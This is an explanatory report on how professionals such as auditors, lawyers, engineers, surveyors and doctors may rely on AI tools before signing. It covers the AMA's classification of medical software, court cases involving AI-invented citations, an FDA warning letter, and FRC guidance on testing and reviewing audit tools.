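The AMA uses retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service. Suppose a family doctor's clinic photographs the eyes of a patient with diabetes. The software grades the damage to the retina, reports that the patient has diabetic eye disease and recommends a referral to a specialist. The grade is a derived parameter and the diagnosis is a conclusion. Nobody interprets the photographs before the software produces its report, so the software is autonomous. It is at Level I because the family doctor decides whether to make the referral. If the software booked the appointment unless the doctor cancelled within a day, it would be at Level II.

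The AMA's augmentative example estimates fractional flow reserve, a ratio that indicates how much a narrowed artery restricts the blood supply to the heart. The software calculates the ratio from a scan. Nobody could read the ratio directly off the image, and it passes the test for a derived parameter. Cardiologists can also measure it with a wire inside the artery, so a developer can compare the estimate with that measurement. The cardiologist considers the ratio along with the patient's symptoms and decides whether to widen the artery. If the software also recommended widening the artery, the same calculation would become part of an autonomous Level I product.

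Software that assesses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is much harder to classify. A table in the earlier appendix lists an algorithm that assesses an ECG for the risk of cardiac dysfunction as assistive. A physician interprets the result and writes the report. Under the revised definition, the class depends on whether the risk is a derived parameter. Assistive output may include phrases such as "suggestive of" and "risk for", while augmentative output includes "risk scores". A product that displays "at risk for cardiac dysfunction" is therefore probably assistive, while one that displays 72 out of 100 is probably augmentative. A programmer could quickly switch between the two displays without changing the model. Classifying the phrase as assistive is also open to challenge, because "at risk" and "not at risk" are categories.

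The classification of "likelihood of" changed even more. The earlier appendix gave the likelihood of a disease process as an example of an autonomous conclusion, but the revised one lists "likelihood of" among the terms that assistive output may contain.

Applicants seem to find the boundary difficult too. The AMA's *Proposed Panel Agenda* (2026) for the September meeting includes a proposed code for an "assistive" ECG assessment that determines the presence and severity of coronary artery disease, and another for an "augmentative" analysis of heart sounds and ECG recordings that detects cardiac dysfunction. Severity sounds like a category, which would make the first product augmentative, and detection was the defining feature of assistive software under the old wording. Judging by these brief descriptions, the two labels would fit better if swapped, though the full applications may explain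 the choice.

A product that fits a class can still fail to get a code or payment. The AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026) records that at its May meeting the panel accepted codes for augmentative analysis of pancreatic, breast and prostate cancer tissue but rejected one for a cancer risk score from medical images. It gives no reasons. Software that finds lung nodules is fairly clearly assistive, yet Medicare has been reluctant to pay for it. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), the physician Lauren Nicola attributes this partly to possible duplication of existing codes.

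### Two questions in one scheme

The difficulty with the ECG comes partly from the scheme's wording, and a sharper definition of a risk score would help. A more fundamental problem is that its three classes mix two criteria, what the output contains and what the physician does.

The definitions of assistive and autonomous software cover both what the software produces and what the physician does. Assistive software produces no parameters or conclusions, and it requires a physician's interpretation and report. Autonomous software produces an interpretation without a physician's concurrent involvement. Levels I to III then depend mostly on who has to act. Software that concludes more usually leaves the physician less to do, but it doesn't have to.

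Suppose a radiologist traces the outline of a tumour on a scan, and software uses the outline to produce a diagnosis. The software can't be assistive, because its output contains a conclusion. It also seems not to be autonomous, because the radiologist took part between input and output. One could call it augmentative on the grounds that the radiologist helped, so its conclusion was not "independent". But then the class depends on the radiologist's involvement, and software that traced the outline itself and produced the same diagnosis would be autonomous.

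The opposite difficulty arises with a simple pump that gives a fixed dose of a drug whenever a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The pump calculates no score and interprets nothing, so it does not meet the definition of autonomous software. Yet it treats the patient until somebody turns it off, as Level III software does.

This is tolerable for billing because the panel considers each application separately and can resolve odd cases by discussion. But someone deciding how much to check before signing needs separate answers to the two questions.

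### Leases and ledgers

The term "assistive" also fits a tool that highlights every passage in a lease about ending it early. However, a radiologist is still supposed to read the whole scan and treat the software's circles as an extra, while a law firm selling its opinion on 2,000 leases wants highlights so that nobody has to read the rest. The output has the same form in both cases, but a miss by the software does far more damage at the law firm, because nobody reads the text it didn't highlight.

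The line between data and interpretation is also less obvious in law. A tool that copies out the rent from a lease supplies data, but one that marks a clause as a tenant's right to leave is already interpreting the clause, and two competent lawyers might disagree with that interpretation if the lease is badly drafted.

Auditors could reasonably call a tool "augmentative" if it scores each ledger entry for fraud risk to help them choose which entries to investigate. But in medicine, the label requires evidence. Auditors have no established measure of suspiciousness comparable to a pressure-wire reading in an artery, and if they don't investigate the low-scoring entries, they won't learn how many were fraudulent. A vendor could therefore call its auditing tool augmentative without evidence close to what medicine requires.

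Some ordinary professional outputs don't clearly fit any class. For example, the bank financing the lease sale will care about the average time left on the leases. Producing an average is not enough to make software augmentative. Read literally, the definition of assistive software excludes it too, because an average is a quantity and therefore a derived parameter. A written summary of a lease is neither a quantity nor a category, and it need not contain a conclusion, so it could pass for assistive output even though its value depends largely on what the tool left out.

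A tool that drafts the sentence "the leases contain no unusual rights for tenants" has drawn a conclusion, so it can fairly be called autonomous. If the partner must accept or reject the draft, the tool is at Level I. Levels II and III are unsuitable for the opinion itself, because a certificate sent to the bank automatically unless the partner objected would carry the name of someone who might never have opened it. Failing to object would also not satisfy British company law, which requires an individual auditor to sign the audit report. Those levels could still apply to some of the work before the signature, such as an agent that requests missing invoices from a client unless the auditor stops it.

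Level III also depends on the doctor being able to correct the treatment along the way, by changing the program's settings when blood sugar drifts. But the bank makes its loan once, and may discover a missed break clause only when the tenant leaves four years later.

Level I, like the levels on the general scales, does not specify how much the person checks. The family doctor can check a diagnosis of diabetic eye disease by looking at photographs of two eyes, but the partner would have to read 2,000 leases to check the sentence about unusual rights.

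## What a signature asserts and which judgements stay with the signer

A partner who signs the opinion on the 2,000 leases may be vouching for the conclusion, for their own belief in it, or for the work behind it. Professional rules differ on which of these the signer must be able to vouch for and on how much of the work the signer may delegate.

### Four things a signature can assert

The opinion includes the sentence "The leases contain no unusual rights for tenants." By signing the opinion, the partner could be asserting any of four things.

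- The sentence is true.
- The partner believes it.
- The work behind it met a standard. For example, a competent person or a properly tested tool looked for such rights in every lease.
- The partner will answer for it if it turns out to be wrong.

These assertions are normally all true together, so the bank has no reason to separate them. When the partner signs a correct draft without reading it, only some of them are true. The sentence is correct, and the bank has someone to hold responsible for it. But the partner can hardly believe a sentence they have never seen, except through general confidence in the tool. And if the standard requires a check before signing, the work did not meet it.

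| What the partner did | True? | Believed? | Standard met? | Partner answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked properly, and the opinion is correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checked properly, but the seller had hidden an amendment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a good defence |
| Signed a correct draft unread | Yes | Barely | No | Yes, though the bank has lost nothing |
| Signed a wrong draft unread | No | Barely | No | Yes |

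The partner did the same thing in the last two rows, and only luck or the quality of the tool made one opinion true and the other false. If the bank found out that the partner had signed the correct draft without reading it, it could reasonably complain, because the partner would have signed a wrong one just as readily.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1000* requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance, which is "a high level of assurance" but not an absolute one, so a signed opinion does not guarantee that a company's accounts are right. The auditor should give a clean opinion only after following the board's standards and gathering enough evidence to conclude that the accounts present the company's position fairly. Whether an opinion is correct therefore does not show whether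 the auditor met the standard.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document in a US federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments have a proper basis and the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. An honest belief isn't enough if the lawyer made no inquiry.

In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court considered lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist. A lawyer who puts false material before a court can be in contempt only if they knew it was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so negligence is not enough. However, substandard work alone can lead to a referral to the lawyer's regulator, and a lawyer who files false citations without checking them will probably face one.

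### What an audit partner must do in person

ISA 220, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out the duties of the partner in charge of an audit. The UK version, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220* (2021), applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022. Where a requirement includes the phrase "shall take responsibility for", the partner may assign the task to suitably skilled members of the team. Where a requirement lacks that phrase, the IAASB intends the partner to meet it personally, though the partner may gather information from others.

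The partner can therefore leave most of the detailed reviewing to managers, but before signing must personally:

- review the documents on significant matters and significant judgements, including any difficult or contentious ones
- determine, from the documents and from discussion with the team, that there is enough appropriate evidence to support the conclusions
- review the accounts and the audit report itself.

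The explanatory notes add that the partner "need not review all audit documentation".

The partner must also be involved throughout the audit. The Financial Reporting Council lists signs of too little involvement, such as a late review of the audit plan, poorly briefed staff and no evidence that the partner directed them. A partner who let AI agents run an audit from start to finish and then read every page of the results might still fall short, because by then it would be too late to change the plan.

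The American rules are similar. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, a partner may ask others to help supervise and review, but their help does not "replace or reduce" the partner's responsibility. The partner must still review enough of the documents to determine that the team performed the audit as planned, that the significant judgements were appropriate, that the evidence supports the conclusions, and that the team has identified and made the required communications. The PCAOB's *AS 2101*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, applies the same rule on responsibility to audit planning. For other American audits, the counterpart to ISA 220 is SAS 146, issued by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body.

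AI agents do not fit these rules well. The UK standard defines the audit team as the partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures, and it classes software as a technological resource. The partner can ordinarily depend on the firm's process for approving such tools. If the firm has not approved a tool, the partner may consider whether it works as intended and whether the staff know how to use it. KPMG's agents analysed data and drafted findings, which would make a person a member of the team, but the standard classes them as technological resources, like spreadsheets.

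### What lawyers, engineers and surveyors must do

American lawyers have supervisory duties under the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), which apply where a state has adopted them. Rule 5.1 requires partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the professional rules. Rule 5.3 extends similar duties to help from people who are not lawyers. In July 2024 the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion that applies these duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if an earlier manual check of a smaller set found the tool's summaries accurate.

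That example is close to the lease sale, and it would suit the partner very well. But an article in the National Law Review calls part of the opinion wrong, namely a passage under which a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. The Mississippi Bar has repeated the passage word for word. The objection is strong for legal research, because a tool marketed for legal work can still invent a case, and good experience with last month's model may not apply to this month's. It is weaker for brainstorming, which the passage also covers, since a lawyer can discard a bad idea without verifying it.

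English judges have been stricter about research. In *Ayinde*, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments, before using them to advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The judges said this was no different from a lawyer's responsibility when relying on a trainee's work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's rules likewise make solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

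A later ruling seems to go further. According to SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* (2026), the judge in *Cork v Smith* said that lawyers cannot delegate legal research or reasoning to AI, although it may help as a starting point. Taken literally, this conflicts with the comparison to trainees, because solicitors delegate research to trainees every day. The two rulings are consistent if "delegate" means handing over the task and using the result without further thought.

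In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a design must have been in "responsible charge" of it. The model law that state licensing boards draw on defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control. An engineer who chooses the loads and the method, has an AI tool run the calculations and questions the results can plausibly claim to be in charge. One who receives a finished design from a client's AI tool has a much weaker claim, even after checking all of it. Some states let an engineer adopt someone else's design after a sufficiently thorough review, so whether the second engineer may seal the design depends partly on the state.

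Surveyors, including many property valuers, have the most detailed rules on AI. Pullinger and Rowlands (2025), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, set out requirements that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has applied worldwide since 9 March 2026. They cover any AI output with a material impact on the service, such as a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on when writing a report. For each such output, the surveyor or firm must record in writing:

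- any relevant assumptions
- the main concerns about the output's reliability, and the reasons for them
- whether anything could reduce those concerns
- whether the output can reasonably be used for its purpose.

A named, qualified surveyor must prepare this record or supervise its preparation, and must accept responsibility for using the output. If the output cannot reasonably be used, the client must be told in writing. Clients can also ask for information about the firm's decisions on reliability. Unlike a signature alone, that information gives them some evidence that the work met a standard.

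The RICS rules make an exception for automated or high-volume work, where Pullinger and Rowlands consider it generally "neither necessary nor proportionate" to scrutinise each output. The firm must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output, including those nobody checked.

### When nobody checked

The High Court heard two cases together in *Ayinde*. In the first, a homeless man challenged Haringey council in London for failing to provide temporary accommodation. A pupil barrister (a barrister still in training) drafted and signed the legal grounds for the claim, citing five cases that do not exist. The barrister also stated that the law required the council to provide accommodation, when the relevant section uses only the word "may".

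The law centre that had hired the barrister did not normally check barristers' citations. The council's solicitor looked for the cited cases, could not find them and asked for copies. The barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre sent it with two pronouns changed. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and sent the matter to their regulators.

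The barrister denied using AI. The High Court said that she had either included the fake citations deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully, and that either would be contempt of court. The judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and questions about her training and supervision remained unanswered, but they warned that their decision was not a precedent.

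Her defence resembled that of a signer whose unread draft turns out to be correct. She argued that the legal principles were sound and that other cases supported them, so only the citations were wrong. The court said this "entirely misses the point". The defence was also weak on its facts, because the description of the council's duty was wrong. Even if every principle had been right, the citations would still have been false, because a citation asserts that a particular court decided a particular thing. The council's lawyers spent time searching for decisions that no court had made.

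In the second case, a businessman claimed £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. He did legal research with publicly available AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor included it in a witness statement of his own without verifying it. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the real cases did not contain the passages quoted from them. One fake decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false, but found "a lamentable failure" to check them and referred him to his regulator.

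A barrister had also seen the documents in that case. He advised against making the application, but apparently did not mention that any citations were false. He was apparently assessing the merits of the application, so his review did not help. The judgment's appendix describes a similar failure in a 2025 California case, *Lacey v State Farm*. After the court pointed out two false citations in a brief, the lawyers corrected those two and refiled the brief with many other false citations still in it.

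Large firms have had similar trouble, as in the High Court case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), which involved the law firm Pinsent Masons. SCC Online reports that the judge indicated a clear explanation and an apology might have ended the matter as a regrettable error that caused no real harm, provided the firm paid the costs. Responsibility for a signed document therefore includes explaining honestly what went wrong.

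Courts also have to decide who is responsible when the signer relied on someone else's work. Solicitor News reports that a solicitor accepted responsibility for documents with false citations and admitted that he had not verified a paralegal's research. In what appears to be the same case, Legal Futures' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA for fake AI-generated cases* quotes the judge as saying that the solicitor's signature on a statement of truth made the criticism "all the more valid". In another case, however, reported in Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases*, the judge found that administrative staff had put the false material before the court. He ordered the firm to pay costs and did not separately refer the solicitor.

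The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dealt with unchecked AI work in a warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). Purolea, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records without properly reviewing them. Investigators told the owner that before distributing any products she should have validated her manufacturing process, which means showing that it reliably produces what it is supposed to. She replied that she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

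The FDA treated the failure to review the documents as a violation in itself. The company has stopped production. If it resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output. The investigators also found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) notes that this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

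Purolea's missing validation is harder to catch in review than a fake citation. The owner could have read every document the agents wrote without finding any mention of the requirement, so only a reviewer who already knew about it could have noticed that the validation was missing.

These cases are a skewed sample. A lawyer on the other side has good reason to look up a citation, and it is easy to notice when the cited case doesn't exist. A bank that receives a wrong summary of a lease may not notice the error for years. The cases also involve people who barely checked, so they provide little evidence about how well careful review works.

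### Whether judgement requires reading everything

Cases like these can seem to show that signers must read everything an AI tool produces.

1. A signer must exercise professional judgement.
2. Nobody can exercise judgement on work they have not examined.
3. So the signer must examine all AI work in full.

The PCAOB requires auditors to exercise professional judgement, which it describes as applying training, knowledge and experience to make informed decisions. RICS requires surveyors to use professional judgement when deciding whether an AI output is reliable. But neither rule requires the signer to make a separate judgement about every item.

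Signers routinely rely on work they have not examined. In an example from the Financial Reporting Council's notes, an audit partner may reduce the review of a team member's work on a client's computer systems if the same person did that work last year and the systems have not changed much. The partner decides how much to read by judging the person's record and the stability of the task.

Specialists are a harder case because the signer may be unable to check their work fully. Suppose an audit firm's own geologist estimates how much copper is left in a client's mine. The PCAOB requires the auditors to review the geologist's report and evaluate whether it follows their instructions and fits the other evidence. If the geologist has no reasonable basis for an important assumption, the auditors ordinarily need to do more work or ask the geologist to do it. The auditors can do all this without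 being able to estimate copper reserves themselves.

Drug makers may also rely on laboratory tests they did not run. US rules let them accept a supplier's certificate of analysis for an ingredient if they run at least one identity test on it and periodically confirm that the supplier's results are reliable. Purolea also used suppliers' certificates, and the FDA objected that the company had never established whether their analyses were reliable.

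A better second premise is that a signer needs adequate grounds for relying on the work. Those grounds can come from reading it or from evidence about the person or tool that produced it.

A defender of full review could reply that in most of these examples somebody competent did examine the work. The junior auditor looked at the computer systems, and the geologist studied the samples. But if a tool reads 2,000 leases and the partner reads none, nobody has exercised judgement on them. This is a serious objection, and the firm can't answer it just by comparing the tool to a trainee.

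In a medical laboratory, an automated analyser can measure the sugar in a blood sample without anyone examining the sample. Doctors accept the result because laboratory staff have tested the machine, regularly run samples with known values through it and follow up strange readings. So it can be reasonable to rely on unexamined work if people have checked the process thoroughly enough.

But an analyser does a narrow task, and its staff know how large its errors tend to be. Extracting the rent from a lease is fairly similar, because the firm can run the tool on leases whose rents it already knows and count the mistakes. Deciding whether a badly drafted clause gives the tenant an unusual right is much less similar, because lawyers may disagree about the right answer and the next bad clause may be bad in a new way. The firm can therefore have good grounds for relying on the rents the tool extracts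 but not on its conclusions about such clauses.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the second premise, though full checking may still be right for particular work. The High Court requires it for legal research and called checking against an authoritative source "the critical safeguard". It doubted that asking the tool not to answer when unsure, as one tribunal had suggested, would materially help. Looking up a citation takes minutes, and a single fake can mislead a court. The FDA requires review of any AI output in Purolea's drug-making work, where one wrong procedure could affect every batch.

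RICS and the ABA's opinion both allow less than full checking. The RICS exception depends on automation and volume, but the expected harm from a missed error is a better basis for deciding how much to check. High volume makes full checking take longer, but it does not make each output less important. One missed break clause among 2,000 leases could cost the bank more than a hundred misspelled tenant names.

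### The judgements that stay with a person

Regulators reserve certain decisions, most clearly the final opinion, to a person, even where the signer may leave much of the work unread. Under the ABA's opinion, lawyers may not rely on an AI tool alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. In audit, the partner must also decide whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the team's significant judgements were appropriate. A named surveyor must take responsibility for relying on an AI output.

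Deciding what to examine also stays with the signer. According to the Financial Reporting Council's notes, the partner uses professional judgement to identify which of the team's judgements were significant. If an AI tool made this selection, the partner would see only what the tool had picked. So in the lease sale, the partner could let the tool propose which clauses are unusual, but should decide what counts as unusual and open some of the leases where the tool found nothing.

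Regulators give three main reasons for keeping such decisions with a person: competence, independence and accountability. The case for each is different.

The PCAOB expects auditors to develop competence through education, supervised experience and training. An AI tool has none of these in the usual sense, but they matter mainly as signs that somebody will do the work well. If tests showed that a tool found unusual clauses more reliably than lawyers did, that would be a reason to use it for that task, but the signer would still need to be competent. Pullinger and Rowlands require surveyors who use AI to understand its basic limitations and the ways it fails, and somebody has to know enough to notice when a requirement is missing, as in Purolea's case.

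Independence is mostly a concern for auditors. They are not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they could not judge the client impartially. An AI tool has no shares or job prospects at the client, but its vendor may do a lot of business with the client. The client's finance team may also have used the same model to prepare the accounts, in which case an audit tool built on that model could miss the same errors. The partner who signs can address these connections only if they know about them.

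Accountability is the reason least affected by better technology. RICS argues that AI saves time safely only if a surveyor frames the work at the start and takes responsibility for the result, which the AI system cannot do. A better tool would still hold no licence that could be revoked. But accountability supports only the last of the four assertions, that the signer will answer for the work. A partner with ten minutes left before the deadline can accept full liability for an opinion on 2,000 leases, but cannot work out in that time whether the evidence supports it.

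## Kinds of review, and how testing a tool can replace some of them

The partner in the lease sale can get evidence for the opinion by having somebody check the tool's output, or by having the tool tested beforehand on leases whose contents the firm already knows. Checks vary widely in how long they take and which errors they reveal, and a test can measure some errors that no practical check would find.

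### Six ways to check a tool's work

The table lists six kinds of check, from most to least demanding for the person doing them. The order is rough, because an approver who reads everything first may do more work than any other reviewer. Approving at control points and handling escalated cases are forms of oversight, because the tool is still working when they happen.

| Check | What a person does in the lease sale | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
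|---|---|---|---|
| Redoing the work independently | Reads each lease and fills in the table without seeing the tool's entries, then compares the two | Almost all, including omissions | Mistakes the person also makes |
| Comparing output with source | Opens the lease at the clause the tool cites and checks the entry | Invented and distorted entries | Clauses the tool left out |
| Reading for plausibility | Reads the finished table or draft without opening any leases | Contradictions, impossible dates, strange rents | Anything wrong that looks reasonable |
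| Approving at control points | Looks at the work when the tool stops, for example before it drops clauses from the report | A wrong turn, before later steps build on it | Errors that the material shown for approval does not include |
| Handling escalated cases | Decides only the clauses that the tool refers | Errors in cases the tool flags as uncertain | Confident errors |
| Reviewing after release | Compares the signed opinion with later events, such as a tenant leaving | Errors with visible consequences | Errors nobody has a reason to notice |

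The Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists five faults in the output of language models: hallucinations, omissions, distortions of meaning or emphasis, faulty reasoning, and inconsistencies. Anyone who checks the output against the lease will see that a quoted clause does not exist or that a rent is wrong. This check can miss faulty reasoning, because every quoted clause may be accurate. To catch it, the reviewer should work out an answer before looking at the tool's. A reader can spot some inconsistencies from the output alone, such as a lease that ends before it begins.

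Omissions are the hard case, since there is nothing on the page to check.

### Looking for what is missing

Auditors have long dealt with omissions by choosing which record to start from. To find missing sales, they start from the delivery notes and look for the matching ledger entries. Starting from the ledger and looking for delivery notes can reveal invented sales, but not sales that nobody recorded.

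Suppose 100 of the 2,000 leases let the tenant leave early. The tool flags 90 leases, 84 of them correctly. A trainee who looks up all 90 clauses will find the six false alarms in an afternoon, and the list will then look perfect. But the tool also missed 16 leases, about one in every 120 of the 1,910 it did not flag. Finding them all means reading all 1,910, which takes 955 hours at half an hour each.

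Most of the quicker checks are poor at catching clauses the tool has missed. A partner who knows shopping centres might wonder why one of them has no break clauses, but would probably not notice a single missing clause in an office block. Escalation fails because the tool does not refer clauses it didn't detect. An approver at a control point usually sees only the list of clauses the tool found.

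A well-designed tool can make some omissions visible. If it must write an entry for every lease, even if only "no break clause found", a skipped lease leaves a blank row. This does not help when the tool processes a lease but interprets it incorrectly.

Testing is more useful, because the tester knows the answers in advance. The firm could take 300 leases that its lawyers have already read closely and that contain 45 break clauses. If the tool finds 42 of them, the firm can estimate how often it misses one, which it couldn't do by checking the clauses the tool flagged in the live job. The estimate is rough with so few clauses, but the firm can use the same leases to test the next version of the tool without its lawyers having to read them again.

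### The regulator's three risks and four safeguards

The FRC wrote its guidance mainly for the central teams at audit firms that build AI tools and the methods for using them. According to its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the FRC developed the guidance with a working group that includes representatives of eight audit firms, partly to record good practice it had already seen. The guidance covers three risks to audit quality.

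- **Deficient output**: The tool gets something wrong. The model may commit one of the five faults, or an auditor may have given it a vague instruction or an out-of-date memo. In a system with several parts, a small error in one part can grow as others process it. An agent's goal can also drift during a long job, as the system repeatedly compresses the original instruction to save space.
- **Misused output**: The tool is right and a person draws the wrong conclusion. In the FRC's example, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises any it finds. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract and never looks for other obligations that should appear in the accounts.
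- **Non-compliant method**: Everyone uses the tool as the firm's method instructs, but the method does not meet auditing standards. For example, a tool may examine every transaction and provide weaker evidence about each one than an auditor testing a sample would. The method might treat that evidence as stronger than it is.

Checking the tool's output helps mainly with deficient output. To catch misuse, someone has to look at what the auditor did with the output. A reviewer on a single audit is unlikely to catch a bad method, because the reviewer is following it too.

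The FRC recommends four kinds of safeguard against deficient output. The firm can design the system well, for instance by splitting a large task into smaller ones or making the tool cite its sources. It can certify the tool by testing and approving it for a stated use before staff may rely on it. It can train staff and set rules on when and how to use the tool. Finally, it can have people review the output or oversee the work.

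Together these should produce what the FRC calls "appropriate confidence" in the output. The level needed depends on what the auditor will use the output for, and the FRC leaves firms to decide how to reach it. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, the review can be lighter. If auditors write their own instructions for the tool, the firm's central tests predict its performance less well, so the review may need to be heavier.

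Testing and review can substitute for each other. If a tool gets 40 leases wrong and reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors, ten remain. A better tool that gets only ten wrong leaves the same number without review. But the firm knows the better tool's error rate only from testing it on other leases, so the comparison holds only if these leases are similar. The type of error that remains also matters, because reviewers who catch three-quarters of all errors may catch nearly every wrong rent but hardly any missing clauses.

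The FRC also accepts that a procedure with more errors can be better. If 40 of a company's 10,000 contracts contain a problem, a perfect auditor who reads 500 at random will find about two of them. A tool that reads all 10,000 and misses a quarter of the problems will find 30. However, only the auditor's random sample gives a fair estimate of how common the problem is.

### Board minutes: the auditor still reads them

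The FRC considers two tools at a hypothetical firm. One summarises the minutes of a client's board meetings, which auditors use to learn about the client and identify risks.

The firm's tool divides the minutes into numbered passages, and the model must cite a passage for everything it includes. It summarises each meeting separately, searches all the minutes for themes that no single meeting would reveal, and then combines the results. Auditors must use instructions written by specialists, which tell the model to follow the headings in the minutes and to include a matter if its relevance is unclear. Following the headings should make omissions easier to notice, because a reader can see when a whole agenda item is missing.

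Next, the firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors and improves the instructions where the results are poor. The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. If the summary conflicts with what the auditor knows about the client, or affects the risk assessment, the auditor must study the cited passages more closely.

An auditor still has to read the minutes that the tool summarises, so the gain is more in quality than in time. The firm wants the tool to direct the auditor's attention and perhaps bring out something the auditor would have missed. It considered whether a more complex tool could justify a lighter review. It doubted that current models would be consistent enough, and judged that having an auditor read the minutes was the more efficient way to get the confidence it needed.

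Requiring an auditor to read the minutes also lets the firm set a lower pass mark for the tool, because it expects the auditor to catch the additional errors. That expectation could be too optimistic if the auditor reads the fluent summary first and then skims the minutes for confirmation, which is a case of automation bias.

### Contract selection: nobody checks each classification

The other tool helps auditors check whether a company has recorded its revenue correctly. Auditors usually do this by examining a sample of contracts, and the tool picks the contracts most likely to cause errors.

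The tool checks every contract for signs of risk. Some signs are plain, such as a refund, a bonus or an unusually long term, but others take judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods or services gradually. The model extracts the relevant passages and assesses the ones that need judgement, and an ordinary calculator turns the results into a risk score. The auditor then tests in detail every contract that scores above a set threshold.

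The auditor considers whether the results as a whole fit what they know about the client, and decides any questions the tool escalates. The firm does not require anyone to check each contract's classification, but while testing the selected contracts, the auditor should also watch for signs that the tool has misclassified any.

The firm therefore relies heavily on testing. It tests the model with each instruction separately, and tests the scoring on real and invented combinations of risk signs. It then runs the whole tool on a wide range of contracts, including deliberately ambiguous ones to see whether the tool refers those to a person. Because nobody corrects individual classifications in normal use, the FRC considers the tool's performance in testing "a good proxy" for its performance in practice.

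The firm can also catch some of the tool's errors by lowering the threshold. The auditor then spends more hours testing a larger set of contracts, including some risky ones that the tool scored too low.

### Why the examples differ

The auditor uses the summary of the minutes to understand the client, but uses the contract scores only to decide what to examine next. An auditor who examines a harmless contract because of its high score will discover the error, and other work on revenue may still reveal the problem if a risky contract gets a low score. The hypothetical firm takes that other work into account when it decides how accurate the tool has to be.

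The contract tool is probably also easier to test. Specialists can agree in advance which contracts contain a refund clause, then count how many of those clauses the tool finds. Listing everything that matters in a set of board minutes is much harder, because what matters depends on the client.

The auditors' previous practice is just as important, though the FRC gives it little emphasis. The firm's auditors already had to review the board minutes, so relying on the summary alone would have removed an existing check. They only ever read a sample of the contracts, and the tool is meant to give them a better sample. Testing has replaced the auditors' judgement about which contracts to pick, a much smaller step than replacing their examination of the contracts.

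So the law firm can't simply copy the contract example. Without the tool, its trainees would have read all 2,000 leases, and the bank will rely on a statement about all of them. Later work is unlikely to catch a missed break clause. For unusual clauses, the lease sale is more like the board minutes example. The case for light review is better for the rents, because they are easier to test and the firm can also check their total against the seller's rent accounts.

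Neither example includes an error rate, a pass mark or a number of test cases. The FRC leaves these to professional judgement and presents the examples as one possible approach. This is understandable in guidance that covers many kinds of tool, but two firms could both follow it and read very different amounts.

### Certifying a tool, and certifying it again

The FRC expects a firm to certify a tool for a particular use. A tool that passed its tests on English shop leases would need more testing before anyone relied on it for Scottish warehouse leases.

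To certify a tool, the firm examines its inputs, how its parts fit together and its outputs. It can rarely examine the data used to train the model, because vendors may not share it, and it can't examine instructions that staff have yet to write. The firm therefore has to rely more on testing the output than it would for ordinary software. The FRC suggests testing typical cases, unusual ones, and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. It also suggests varying the tests beyond these, because it is hard to predict where the tools will do badly.

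A firm may want to certify a tool again when:

- an update to a component or an input materially changes the tool's performance
- staff want to use the tool for something materially different
- somebody notices a problem with its performance
- auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies change in a relevant way
- a certain amount of time has passed.

The FRC presents these as reasons a firm may have, not as obligations. The reason about updates is hard to apply, because a firm can't tell whether an update has materially changed the tool's performance without testing the tool. The firm could keep the 300 test leases, rerun the tool on them after every update, and repeat the full certification if the results change. This works only if the firm knows about the update. The FRC advises firms to monitor updates and control whether and how they reach the tools that auditors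 use.

Before full certification, a firm may give the tool to a few teams, who often also do all the work the conventional way. KPMG's trial audit followed this pattern. After certification, the firm can keep a record of errors found in use. A review done after an opinion is released comes too late for that opinion, but it can still show that the tool needs more testing.

A good test result can mislead even if nothing has changed since the test. A tool might find every break clause in modern leases but only half of those in leases typed in the 1970s. If a tenth of the break clauses in the test set come from the old leases, the tool will score 95%. A partner who relied on that figure for a client with mostly old leases would greatly overestimate how many clauses the tool finds. The firm should report results separately for each type of lease, and look at the mix of leases in the client's portfolio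 before deciding how much of the tool's work to check.

### Firms that buy their tools

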